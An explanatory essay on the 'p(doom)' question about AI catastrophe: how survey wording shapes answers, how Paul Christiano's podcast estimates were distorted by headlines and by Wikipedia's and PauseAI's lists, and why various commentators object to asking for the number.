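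*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the field, lists the usual meanings of "doom" but does not count how many people have each one in mind, and no published survey appears to do so. The nearest evidence comes from the preparation of the AI Impacts survey, when Grace and her colleagues had test participants think aloud about what the questions meant. She acknowledges that it is still unclear how much of their probability people assign to literal extinction. Some participants wrote about other outcomes, and she thinks the share for extinction may be low. If so, a headline about the "risk of extinction" would misreport answers that were mostly about other outcomes.

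The question can be worded more precisely. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the persuasion tournament, asked a panel how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Everyone on the panel knew roughly what would count, and someone can check the outcome in 2050. But this bar is much lower than the end of humanity, since an accident that kills 50 people would meet it.

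### Private and public answers

All these studies varied questionnaires, so they show that wording and scale can change an answer, but they don't measure the effect of an audience. People usually fill in surveys alone, and their names don't appear beside their numbers in the results, whereas a podcast guest's employer, colleagues and critics may all be listening.

People may be more guarded in public. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a post about Bensinger's survey of 44 people, was surprised that the survey's results ranked about fourth-highest among roughly fifteen estimates, and suggested that publicity and attribution might favour lower figures. That could happen because people lower their numbers, or because those with high numbers prefer not to publish them. But the surveys and individual estimates also involved different people and questions.

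When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he made a stronger claim in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", and that he hears the same people express fear privately. He was in a position to know, but he named nobody and gave no figures, and being afraid does not necessarily mean having a higher p(doom).

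A direct test would ask the same people the same question in private and on the air. Comparing one group's private answers with another group's public ones would take a lot of people, because experts disagree so much. With a spread as wide as in the 2023 survey, by a standard rule of thumb, reliably detecting a difference of five points would take about 340 people in each group. Asking each person twice removes most of that variation, but someone who has just written down 20% may repeat it to be consistent. The researcher could reduce this effect by leaving a few weeks between the two answers and randomizing their order. Nobody appears to have published such a test, although a podcast host with enough willing guests could run one.

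## What did headlines and lists do to the answers?

On 27 April 2023, Paul Christiano published eight estimates of what might go wrong once people build powerful AI. Wikipedia's table of p(doom)s later listed a single figure for him, 50%, and cited a newspaper article with that number in its headline.

### What Christiano said on Bankless

Christiano's interview with the Bankless hosts came out in late April, first to subscribers. *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (Adams and Hoffman, 2023) has a chapter called "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI", which takes up two minutes of the nearly two-hour episode. *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in 'doom'* (Business Insider, 2023) reports that the hosts asked him about a "full-out Eliezer Yudkowsky doom scenario".

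He gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. He expected progress to speed up over about a year, a slower change than Yudkowsky expected, and said that many disasters might then "feel like AI problems" because they happened so soon after people built AI. Overall, he thought there might be "up to a 50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reached human level. The second figure evidently included disasters that the first left out, but he didn't define doom.

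Hoffman, one of Christiano's hosts, told subscribers in *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano* that there was a 10–20% chance of misaligned AI leading to a catastrophe for the human race, and did not mention the higher figure of 50%. Scott Alexander's list of estimates, which the SSC Podcast (2023) carried in March, had also put Christiano at 10–20%.

### "My views on 'doom'"

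Christiano then wrote a post called "My views on 'doom'", largely because people had misinterpreted numbers he gave on a podcast. He distinguished dying from having a bad future, and dying because of AI from dying of something else soon afterwards.

| Outcome | Estimate | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build, 7% from smarter systems that AI builds later |
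| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive wars |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths for other reasons, 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

By "powerful" he meant capable enough to make human labour obsolete. The 46% is close to the 50/50 from the podcast, so it is probably what he meant by doom there. AI takeover accounts for less than half of the 46%, and 26 of the 46 points cover outcomes in which most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives.

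Christiano's estimates allowed for people's efforts to prevent a disaster. In the comments, he said that without any such effort he would raise the 15% to about 50%. He warned that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, and asked readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". Only the 15% had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. One reader, whose own figure for an irreversibly damaged future was 80–90%, replied that he had thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%. Evidently, people who followed the subject closely had mistaken his estimate for one event for his estimate of another before any newspaper did.

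### The headlines of 3 May

Six days after the post, the British newspaper *The Independent* published *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'* (Cuthbertson, 2023). The headline left out the condition that AI must first reach human level, though the text included it. Neither mentioned the post or the 10–20% figure.

The article also changed the outcome that the 50/50 described. It introduced the figure as part of Christiano's warning that AI could lead to the destruction of humanity, then quoted him saying that if all these AI systems were trying to kill us, "they would definitely kill us". A reader would naturally conclude that he saw a 50% chance of AI killing everyone. The nearest figure in his post was 11%, for a takeover that kills most people within ten years. Cuthbertson did print the remark about disasters that "may feel like AI problems", which was the clue to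 what the larger number covered, but few readers could have understood it without an explanation.

"ChatGPT creator" was also misleading, because it made Christiano sound like the maker of a product who had turned against it. He had researched alignment at OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team, according to AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research. He left to do more theoretical work in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. The label has some basis, because he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's preferences that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. Business Insider illustrated its own article with a photograph of Sam Altman, although Altman had not made the remarks.

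Other journalists wrote different headlines from the same two minutes. Business Insider put 50% in its headline but gave the 10–20% first in its text. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*, which retold Business Insider's article, reported both figures but wrote that the takeover would happen "eventually", a word missing from Christiano's quoted answer. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* gave only the top of the 10–20% range. The best headline was Bove's (2023), *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*, because it went on to specify a takeover with many or most "humans dead".

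Journalists have also read sources as more reassuring than they were. According to a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the wording of a 2019 essay by Christiano led journalists to conclude that the risk of a sudden or violent AI takeover was relatively low.

### Wikipedia's table

Wikipedia's editors adopted the 50% figure, citing only *The Independent*. By June 2025 their table described Christiano as head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, which made his rough guess on a podcast look like a senior official's estimate. The institute did not exist when he spoke to Bankless.

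Altman's entry changed even more. In June 2025, Wikipedia's *P(doom)* gave him ">50%". The source was a June 2016 CNN article, which said he had told a technology forum the previous autumn that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". An editor had converted "most likely" to ">50%", which is literally what it means, but the remark was almost ten years old. It may also have been a joke, since in the usual version Altman adds that there will be great companies in the meantime.

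The entry had disappeared by August 2025. By March 2026 Altman was back at ">0%", this time based on his *MD Meets* interview. Editors had replaced the source used in June with one from a decade later, and he had given a percentage in neither, so the change could mislead readers into thinking that the head of OpenAI had become much less worried in nine months. The two entries are also compatible, because any number above 50 is above zero.

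Copies of the table from those three dates contain other oddities.

| Person | June 2025 | August 2025 | March 2026 | What the person had said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | 50% | 50% | 50% | About 20% |
| Holden Karnofsky | 50% | 50% | 50% | Little sympathy for anyone below 10% or above 90% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | >50% | >50% and 10–20%, labelled | >50% and 10–20%, labelled | Both, for different purposes |
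| Richard Sutton | 0% | 0%, with a note | No entry | Human extinction is not necessarily bad |
| Roko Mijic | No entry | No entry | −60% to −50% | "My P(doom) is negative 50%" |

Bengio's 50% was the chance he gave of AI reaching human level within a decade, one of the inputs to his p(doom) estimate. A footnote to Wikipedia's table quoted the inputs, yet the wrong figure stayed up for at least nine months. Alexander's list had also given Karnofsky 50% in 2023, but with a warning, missing from Wikipedia, that this answered "a somewhat related question".

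In June, Sutton, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, looked like an optimist because his p(doom) was listed as zero. By August, editors had added a note explaining that he doesn't regard human extinction as necessarily bad, so readers can't tell from the zero whether he expects people to survive. Mijic, known for a LessWrong thought experiment about a vengeful AI, gave a number that can't be a probability. Perhaps he meant that AI would make other catastrophes less likely.

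Editors later added a column of dates, which introduced some new errors. Shane Legg's 5–50% is dated 23 May 2025, although he gave that answer to Kruel in 2011. According to the reference at the foot of the page, 23 May 2025 is the day an editor consulted the interview. Marc Andreessen's 0% is also dated too late, to June 2024, three months after the *New Yorker* profile it comes from. The error matters more for Legg, because it makes an answer he gave long before ChatGPT look like his judgement of present-day AI.

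Jan Leike's range is dated 12 July 2023. Wikipedia gives the same wrong date for the December Fast Company article from which editors originally took the figure. Two other estimates from that article, Grady Booch's and Dan Hendrycks's, have the correct date. As of March 2026, Dario Amodei's entry still listed his old estimate of 10–25%, but cited the newer Axios article in which he had said 25%.

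### PauseAI's ranking

Wikipedia now lists people more or less alphabetically. PauseAI ranks them, although it acknowledges on the same page that comparison is "a bit difficult" because people define p(doom) differently and often give no time frame. Its French counterpart, Pause IA, titles its ranking *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques* ("p(doom) ranking of scientists").

Ranking a range means reducing it to a single number. PauseAI places Leike's 10–90% next to the 50% given by Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI. It places Amodei's 10–25% just above the chance of dying from one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, about 17%. Both placements are consistent with using the midpoint of each range. If PauseAI had used the lower ends, Leike and Amodei would have tied at 10%.

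Russian roulette is one of several everyday (or at least familiar) dangers in the ranking. The others are a gunshot wound to the chest, a year of weekly BASE jumping and the yearly risk of a shark attack. Ten pulls of the trigger, with a spin of the cylinder before each, kill the player with this probability:

1 − (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 84%

The risk of dying in ten pulls of Russian roulette falls between Yudkowsky's and Hendrycks's p(doom)s. But a game of roulette takes minutes and the risk from sharks covers one year, while many of the p(doom)s listed beside them have no deadline.

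PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, is on the list too, at 40%, with a note that the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'". His figure therefore depends on how well he expects campaigns like his own to do. In October 2024 the list also had a note that Vitalik Buterin's figure "Specifically means AI takeover", but that note was gone by May 2026.

In late 2024 the list began with LeCun, who had the lowest estimate. By May 2026 the order had reversed, with Yampolskiy first, and the page ended with an appeal to join PauseAI. A campaign has an obvious reason to put the highest estimates first, but this one kept LeCun on the page and warned readers that the method behind the AI engineers' average "may be flawed".

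### The case for keeping lists

Mistakes in lists of p(doom)s are easy to find because the lists link to their sources. A reader who doubts Legg's date can open the interview, and few newspaper articles are as easy to check. Wikipedia's editors have since changed Bengio's entry to 20%. In October 2026 they replaced Karnofsky's 50% with 10–90% and added a note to Christiano's entry that cites his post. The note is far better than the 50% alone, though it gives about 20% for "human extinction" where Christiano had mostly written "most humans".

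Lists can also record changes of mind. Wikipedia, for example, notes that Hendrycks's estimate rose. More often, editors replace the old number. Zvi Mowshowitz's estimate went from 60% to 70% between the August 2025 and March 2026 copies, and someone who saw only the later copy would not know that it had changed.

The strongest argument for the lists is that they show how much informed people disagree. *P(doom) ranges from 10 to 99 depending on who you ask*, a forum post based on a search of 392 podcast episodes, criticizes most discussions for reducing the disagreement to "doomers vs optimists". One commenter welcomed the chance to "map out the range of existing views". Because the answers run from almost zero to almost 100%, an error of ten points hardly matters for showing that range, though it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether Christiano is more worried than Bengio.

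A list of famous names also can't show what is typical. Alexander pointed out that his list made it look as if everyone except Yudkowsky put the risk at 50% or below. He knew this was false, but he had trouble thinking of other well-known pessimists who had publicly given a number.

A table can keep the qualifications. The one AI Impacts compiled states the outcome for each estimate, usually with a date and a condition. It includes two estimates from Toby Ord, 10% for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 and 20% for humanity losing control of its future if someone creates a more intelligent being this century. Carlsmith's figure of more than 10% and Nate Soares's 77% both refer to an existential catastrophe by 2070 from the same kind of AI, so readers can see that the two men really disagree. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes the speakers' own sentences instead. Mostaque's includes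 the words "undefined time period", which the 50% alone would omit.

### From the lists back to the speakers

At least one person on the lists had seen a list when he gave an estimate. In March 2024 Yampolskiy posted "I am at 99.999999%" on X with a link to PauseAI's page, and Wikipedia's editors later cited his post for the top of his range.

Journalists used the lists as well. In April 2024, TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gave LeCun's p(doom) as below 0.01% and referred readers to a list for more. PauseAI gives the same examples of doom as the article, a biological weapon and a nuclear war, so TechRadar probably used its list. Wikipedia then cited TechRadar for LeCun's figure. A reader who found the same number in all three places might mistake them for independent reports.

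TechRadar also wrote that "no one else is even close to being so optimistic" as LeCun. Booch and Andreessen had already put their p(doom)s at or near zero, though the claim may have been true of the people on the list. Windows Central's *Will AI end humanity?* reproduced another list, from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* was more careful. It referred readers to PauseAI and Wikipedia for further estimates, but because the survey of AI researchers had set no date, it did not convert their 10% into a yearly risk.

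The lists take numbers from interviews. Shapira asked Destiny for his p(doom) about three minutes into their conversation and returned to it almost an hour later. Wikipedia's entry for Destiny, 5%, cites fifteen seconds of the transcript.

It is harder to show that interviewers take their questions or examples from the lists. The news articles of September 2026 give much the same names, but journalists could have copied them from one another or from their own archives. The numbers sometimes differed. On the day Scribner repeated Amodei's old range, another article in Axios gave his newer figure of 25%.

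## Why did some people object to being asked?

Some of the sharpest criticism of the p(doom) question came from people who took the danger from AI seriously and were used to stating beliefs as percentages. Between 2023 and 2026, several of them argued that routinely asking for a number did more harm than good. Some of their complaints would disappear if people asked more carefully, but others apply to any probability of catastrophe, however precisely someone states it.

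### Doom with nobody harmed

Nathan Barnard raised the earliest of these objections when he proposed on LessWrong that people "taboo" p(doom). In the site's jargon, to taboo a word is to explain the idea without using it.

His complaint was about ethics as well as vagueness. Total utilitarians count every additional happy life as a gain, so they would consider it a catastrophe if humanity missed out on 99.99% of the value it could have created, even if everyone who was ever born lived very well. People who don't think failing to create a happy life is like killing someone might care much more about preventing a permanent dictatorship. Someone's p(doom) therefore depends on their moral views as well as what they expect AI to do.

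One reader replied that the word to avoid was "doom". Asking for someone's probability of human extinction takes hardly any longer and avoids most of Barnard's objection, which is to the label rather than the percentage. Another reader thought even "extinction" was too broad. He wanted one probability for a future in which mindless machines replace humanity, and another for a future in which conscious machines spread a rich culture through the universe. He thought the second was "maybe not so bad", since everyone now alive will die anyway.

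### Forecasts and choices

The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) objected to treating the outcome of AI development as something to predict. His September essay, *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, is an imaginary interview distilled from many real conversations. When the interviewer asks for his probability of doom, he calls the concept "badly misleading" and gives no number.

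Nielsen believed the risk was real and large enough to take very seriously. He was frustrated that people at AI companies talked about their probability of doom as if their own choices had no effect on it. Russell made a similar point to the senators that December when he called doom a decision problem. Nielsen thought the number was useful mainly as marketing, because a high or low figure from a respected person may make others ask why. He disliked concepts that are "good for marketing, but bad for understanding".

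He also pointed out that a convincing warning can prevent the disaster it describes. If someone in the early 1940s had published a convincing argument that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build them. The same difficulty affects every published forecast of a preventable disaster, even one with a carefully defined outcome and date.

When LessWrong users discussed the essay, one put the chance that any human would be alive in a hundred years at 7%, rising to 98% if all AI research stopped or MIRI gained control of it. A user who agreed with Nielsen about p(doom) said this estimate was not misleading at all, because it included a deadline and showed what the writer thought would help. Unlike a single number, the 91-point gap between the two figures shows how much the writer believed depended on human decisions, so the estimate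 was not fatalistic.

Another user defended even the single number, pointing out that people ask whether their side will win a war, or whether a new virus will overwhelm the hospitals, although both depend heavily on what people do. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody should put a probability on something they can influence, but it doesn't address Nielsen's report that employees of AI companies, whose choices matter most, were using the number as an excuse.

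### Talking to outsiders

Isaac King published *Stop talking about p(doom)* on 1 January 2024. He too was worried about AI, and he called the term "actively harmful" to efforts to reduce the risk. He complained that the term was ambiguous and that people used it as a badge, and he also objected to how it sounded to people outside the movement.

King had been arguing on Twitter with supporters of effective accelerationism, who want AI developed as fast as possible. They dismissed p(doom) as a made-up number, and when he tried to explain subjective probability, some of them rejected probability theory altogether. He concluded that people should first get used to percentages on harmless subjects, with statements like "60% I'll go to the party tonight". For AI he recommended plain warnings such as "It's risky" or "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology."

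A user called quetzal_rainbow thought the plain warnings would fail because an opponent would reply that every technology is risky and we are still alive. In this user's view, the only way to answer that is to say how large this particular risk is. King replied that the opponent would then have been the one to bring up probability.

The events of September 2026 give each of them some support. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", in almost the words King had suggested, and his post, which contained no percentage, reached a very large audience. But the coverage soon turned to Hubinger's figure of more than 10% and whether anyone could justify it.

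Christiano also commented on King's post, though he did not defend p(doom). He criticised the more formal term "existential risk", which he thought confused more than it clarified in public discussion. He wrote that it is usually better to name human extinction, AI takeover or whatever else one has in mind. He had done this himself eight months earlier, when he published separate estimates for separate outcomes.

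Another reader thought the numbers were too rough to be worth stating, because if an estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, almost any p(doom) is compatible with almost any other. King replied that the factor should apply to the odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Ten times those odds is 10 to 9, or about 53%, and a tenth of them is 1 to 90, or about 1%. The reader said that this range was still uninformative. However, it excludes both LeCun's answer and Yudkowsky's. The objection that estimates are too rough would apply equally to a question that specified the outcome, the deadline and the condition.

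### Yudkowsky's alternative question

*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a 2025 LessWrong post, reproduces a thread in which Yudkowsky says he spent two decades telling people to stop trading "insane made-up" dates at parties for when AI would arrive. Just as they seemed to be listening, he says, they began trading p(doom)s. His complaint surprised the user who posted the thread, who had half believed, as many people did, that Yudkowsky liked the p(doom) question or had invented it.

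Two of his five objections were familiar by then: that a useful estimate depends on what people do, and that two people with the same number may expect very different things. He added that people used the number to classify one another, like a "weird astrological sign", which made it harder to think about the underlying questions without social pressure. All three are largely complaints about the custom, since two friends could avoid these problems by stating their conditions, explaining their reasons and not judging each other.

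Better wording wouldn't resolve Yudkowsky's remaining two objections. He thought most people lacked the basic calibration training they would need to give such a number meaningfully. He also suspected that forcing a vague intuition into a number could damage the intuition, and said he avoided doing it to himself. One reader had never seen him defend this last claim at length and thought numbers brought more clarity than confusion, partly because people can check them against one another. Another sided with Yudkowsky and compared a p(doom) to an average. Two people at a party who learn that their averages are both seven may think they agree, although the numbers behind the averages might not overlap at all.

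Yudkowsky suggested asking instead, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" The answer would show what someone thinks causes the danger, and the question implies that people can change the future. But the LessWrong user 1a3orn asked whose policy he meant: a United Nations treaty, a rule made by American regulators, or a plan that somehow got into the heads of the twenty most important people at the top laboratories. Others asked how far a policy had to reduce the risk before it counted as preventing extinction. One of them imagined someone asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany invading France in the next fifty years. No policy could have guaranteed that, so a more sensible question would have been what would make peace more likely.

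The replacement question is also too long to ask at a party. A reader noted that p(doom) has to work in tweets and shouted conversations, and somebody proposed "What's your min(pol)?" as a shorter version.

The most direct defence of numbers came from a commenter who thought "What's your P(AI takeover)?" was a perfectly reasonable question. The commenter wrote that it would be "crazy" to discuss the risk of a takeover without ever giving an overall estimate, especially for someone with views as strong as Yudkowsky's. The commenter considered estimates of when AI will arrive even more useful, because they bear more directly on what to do now.

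### A "dumb meme"

In 2026 another LessWrong user called p(doom) a dumb meme, and gave the fullest account of what a conversation loses when it begins with a number. The user's example is an invented pessimist called Gloomer, who starts out with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime. He then learns of a promising alignment technique, which he regards as evidence of 11 to 1 that things will go well. His new odds of extinction are:

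99/1 × 1/11 = 9/1

Gloomer sounds grim when he gives his p(doom) as 90%. He describes the technique when someone asks what has changed his mind lately. His gloom comes from his temperament, but his evidence is worth hearing.

The writer also developed Nielsen's point about choice, using the example of a husband who tells his wife there is an 8% chance they will divorce within five years. She may take this as a lack of commitment and answer 14%, which worries him, and the forecasts help bring about the divorce. Similarly, the head of an AI company who predicts that rivals will never slow down is telling them not to expect cooperation. Listeners can also misread a low number. The writer had met people whose p(doom) was low because they assumed humanity would see the danger and stop in time. A listener who heard only the number would conclude that there was no need to stop.

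Some readers found this unrealistic for ordinary people. One argued that a person whose best and worst possible actions would change the risk by less than a hundredth of a percentage point can forecast it much as they would forecast the weather. That seems right for most people who hear the question at a party, but not for Altman, Amodei or the senators in Schumer's forum.

Zvi Mowshowitz told the writer at a conference that "p(doom)" was at least catchy enough to make people think about a danger they would otherwise ignore. The writer accepted this but thought other phrases could do the same with less confusion.

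Replying under the post, Liron Shapira conceded that if nearly everyone put the risk between 10% and 90%, arguing over whether it was 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests on *Doom Debates* either gave a figure far outside that range or disputed the idea of giving one. He recalled a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, at over 90%, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, at under 0.1%. He thought their policy disagreement followed from those numbers and became much clearer once they had stated them. Each man's politics could instead have influenced his estimate, but either way the audience learned how far apart they were.

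Another commenter argued that "I'm worried about AI risk" is no less vague than a p(doom) of 50%. The writer agreed, but replied that everyone can tell "worried" is vague, whereas a percentage sounds exact, so people don't notice when they have misunderstood each other.

Lina Khan's answer shows that a rough number can be informative. According to *What is "p(doom)"?*, she first called herself an optimist. When the interviewer asked whether that meant zero, she replied, "no, no, more like 15%". Without the follow-up, listeners would probably have guessed a much lower figure. A reader of the 2026 post had noticed something similar among AI safety researchers, who often seem cheerful and rarely mention that they expect to die. Asking for their p(doom) usually gets them to mention it, even if they begin by saying that they dislike the question.

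*In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends the question as a way to decide what to talk about next. If an employee of an AI company says 80%, the writer would discuss what someone in that job ought to do. If the employee says less than 1%, the writer would explain the arguments, assuming that the person either doesn't know them or is "maybe dumb in some ways". That is a poor inference, because people like LeCun have heard the arguments and reject them. The writer does want the number to lead to the question "why?", which would expose the mistake. The essay concedes that p(doom) isn't very useful between people who already know the subject, and that the term is not particularly worth spreading.

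### Who stopped answering?

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, is the clearest case of someone who refuses on principle. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom), he declined because he was not particularly confident in his answer. He added that people who routinely ask for improvised figures give a false impression of how much those figures matter. Unlike Altman, who answered "big enough to take seriously", Nanda openly rejected the request.

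Others changed what they say. King avoids the term "p(doom)" entirely, and one person who discussed Yudkowsky's thread keeps numbers out of LessWrong posts because otherwise about half the comments are about the number.

Some people answer narrower questions. The commenter who defended asking about AI takeover mostly estimates how likely a bad outcome is under a particular safety plan, given particular facts about how AI systems turn out. Rob Bensinger, who ran the 2021 survey, made a chart in 2023 that lets people record their views on many questions. On the funding site Manifund, Quinn Dougherty proposed using an online version of the chart to break p(doom) into parts. The user who posted Yudkowsky's thread thought the chart was too complicated for anything but an occasional survey.

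It is hard to credit these changes to the essays, in which critics expressed a reluctance that already existed. Nanda gave his own reasons, and two months before Nielsen's essay appeared, Leike had told Wiblin that the question was not very useful. Some of the people Kruel emailed in 2011 had declined to give a probability.

Interviewers kept asking the question. Shapira started *Doom Debates* in mid-2024, months after King had urged everyone to drop the term, and a year and a half later he was releasing one or two episodes a week. The writer who called p(doom) a dumb meme had made a shorter version of the complaint as a guest on the show in late 2025, and Shapira kept "What's Your P(Doom)" as its tagline.
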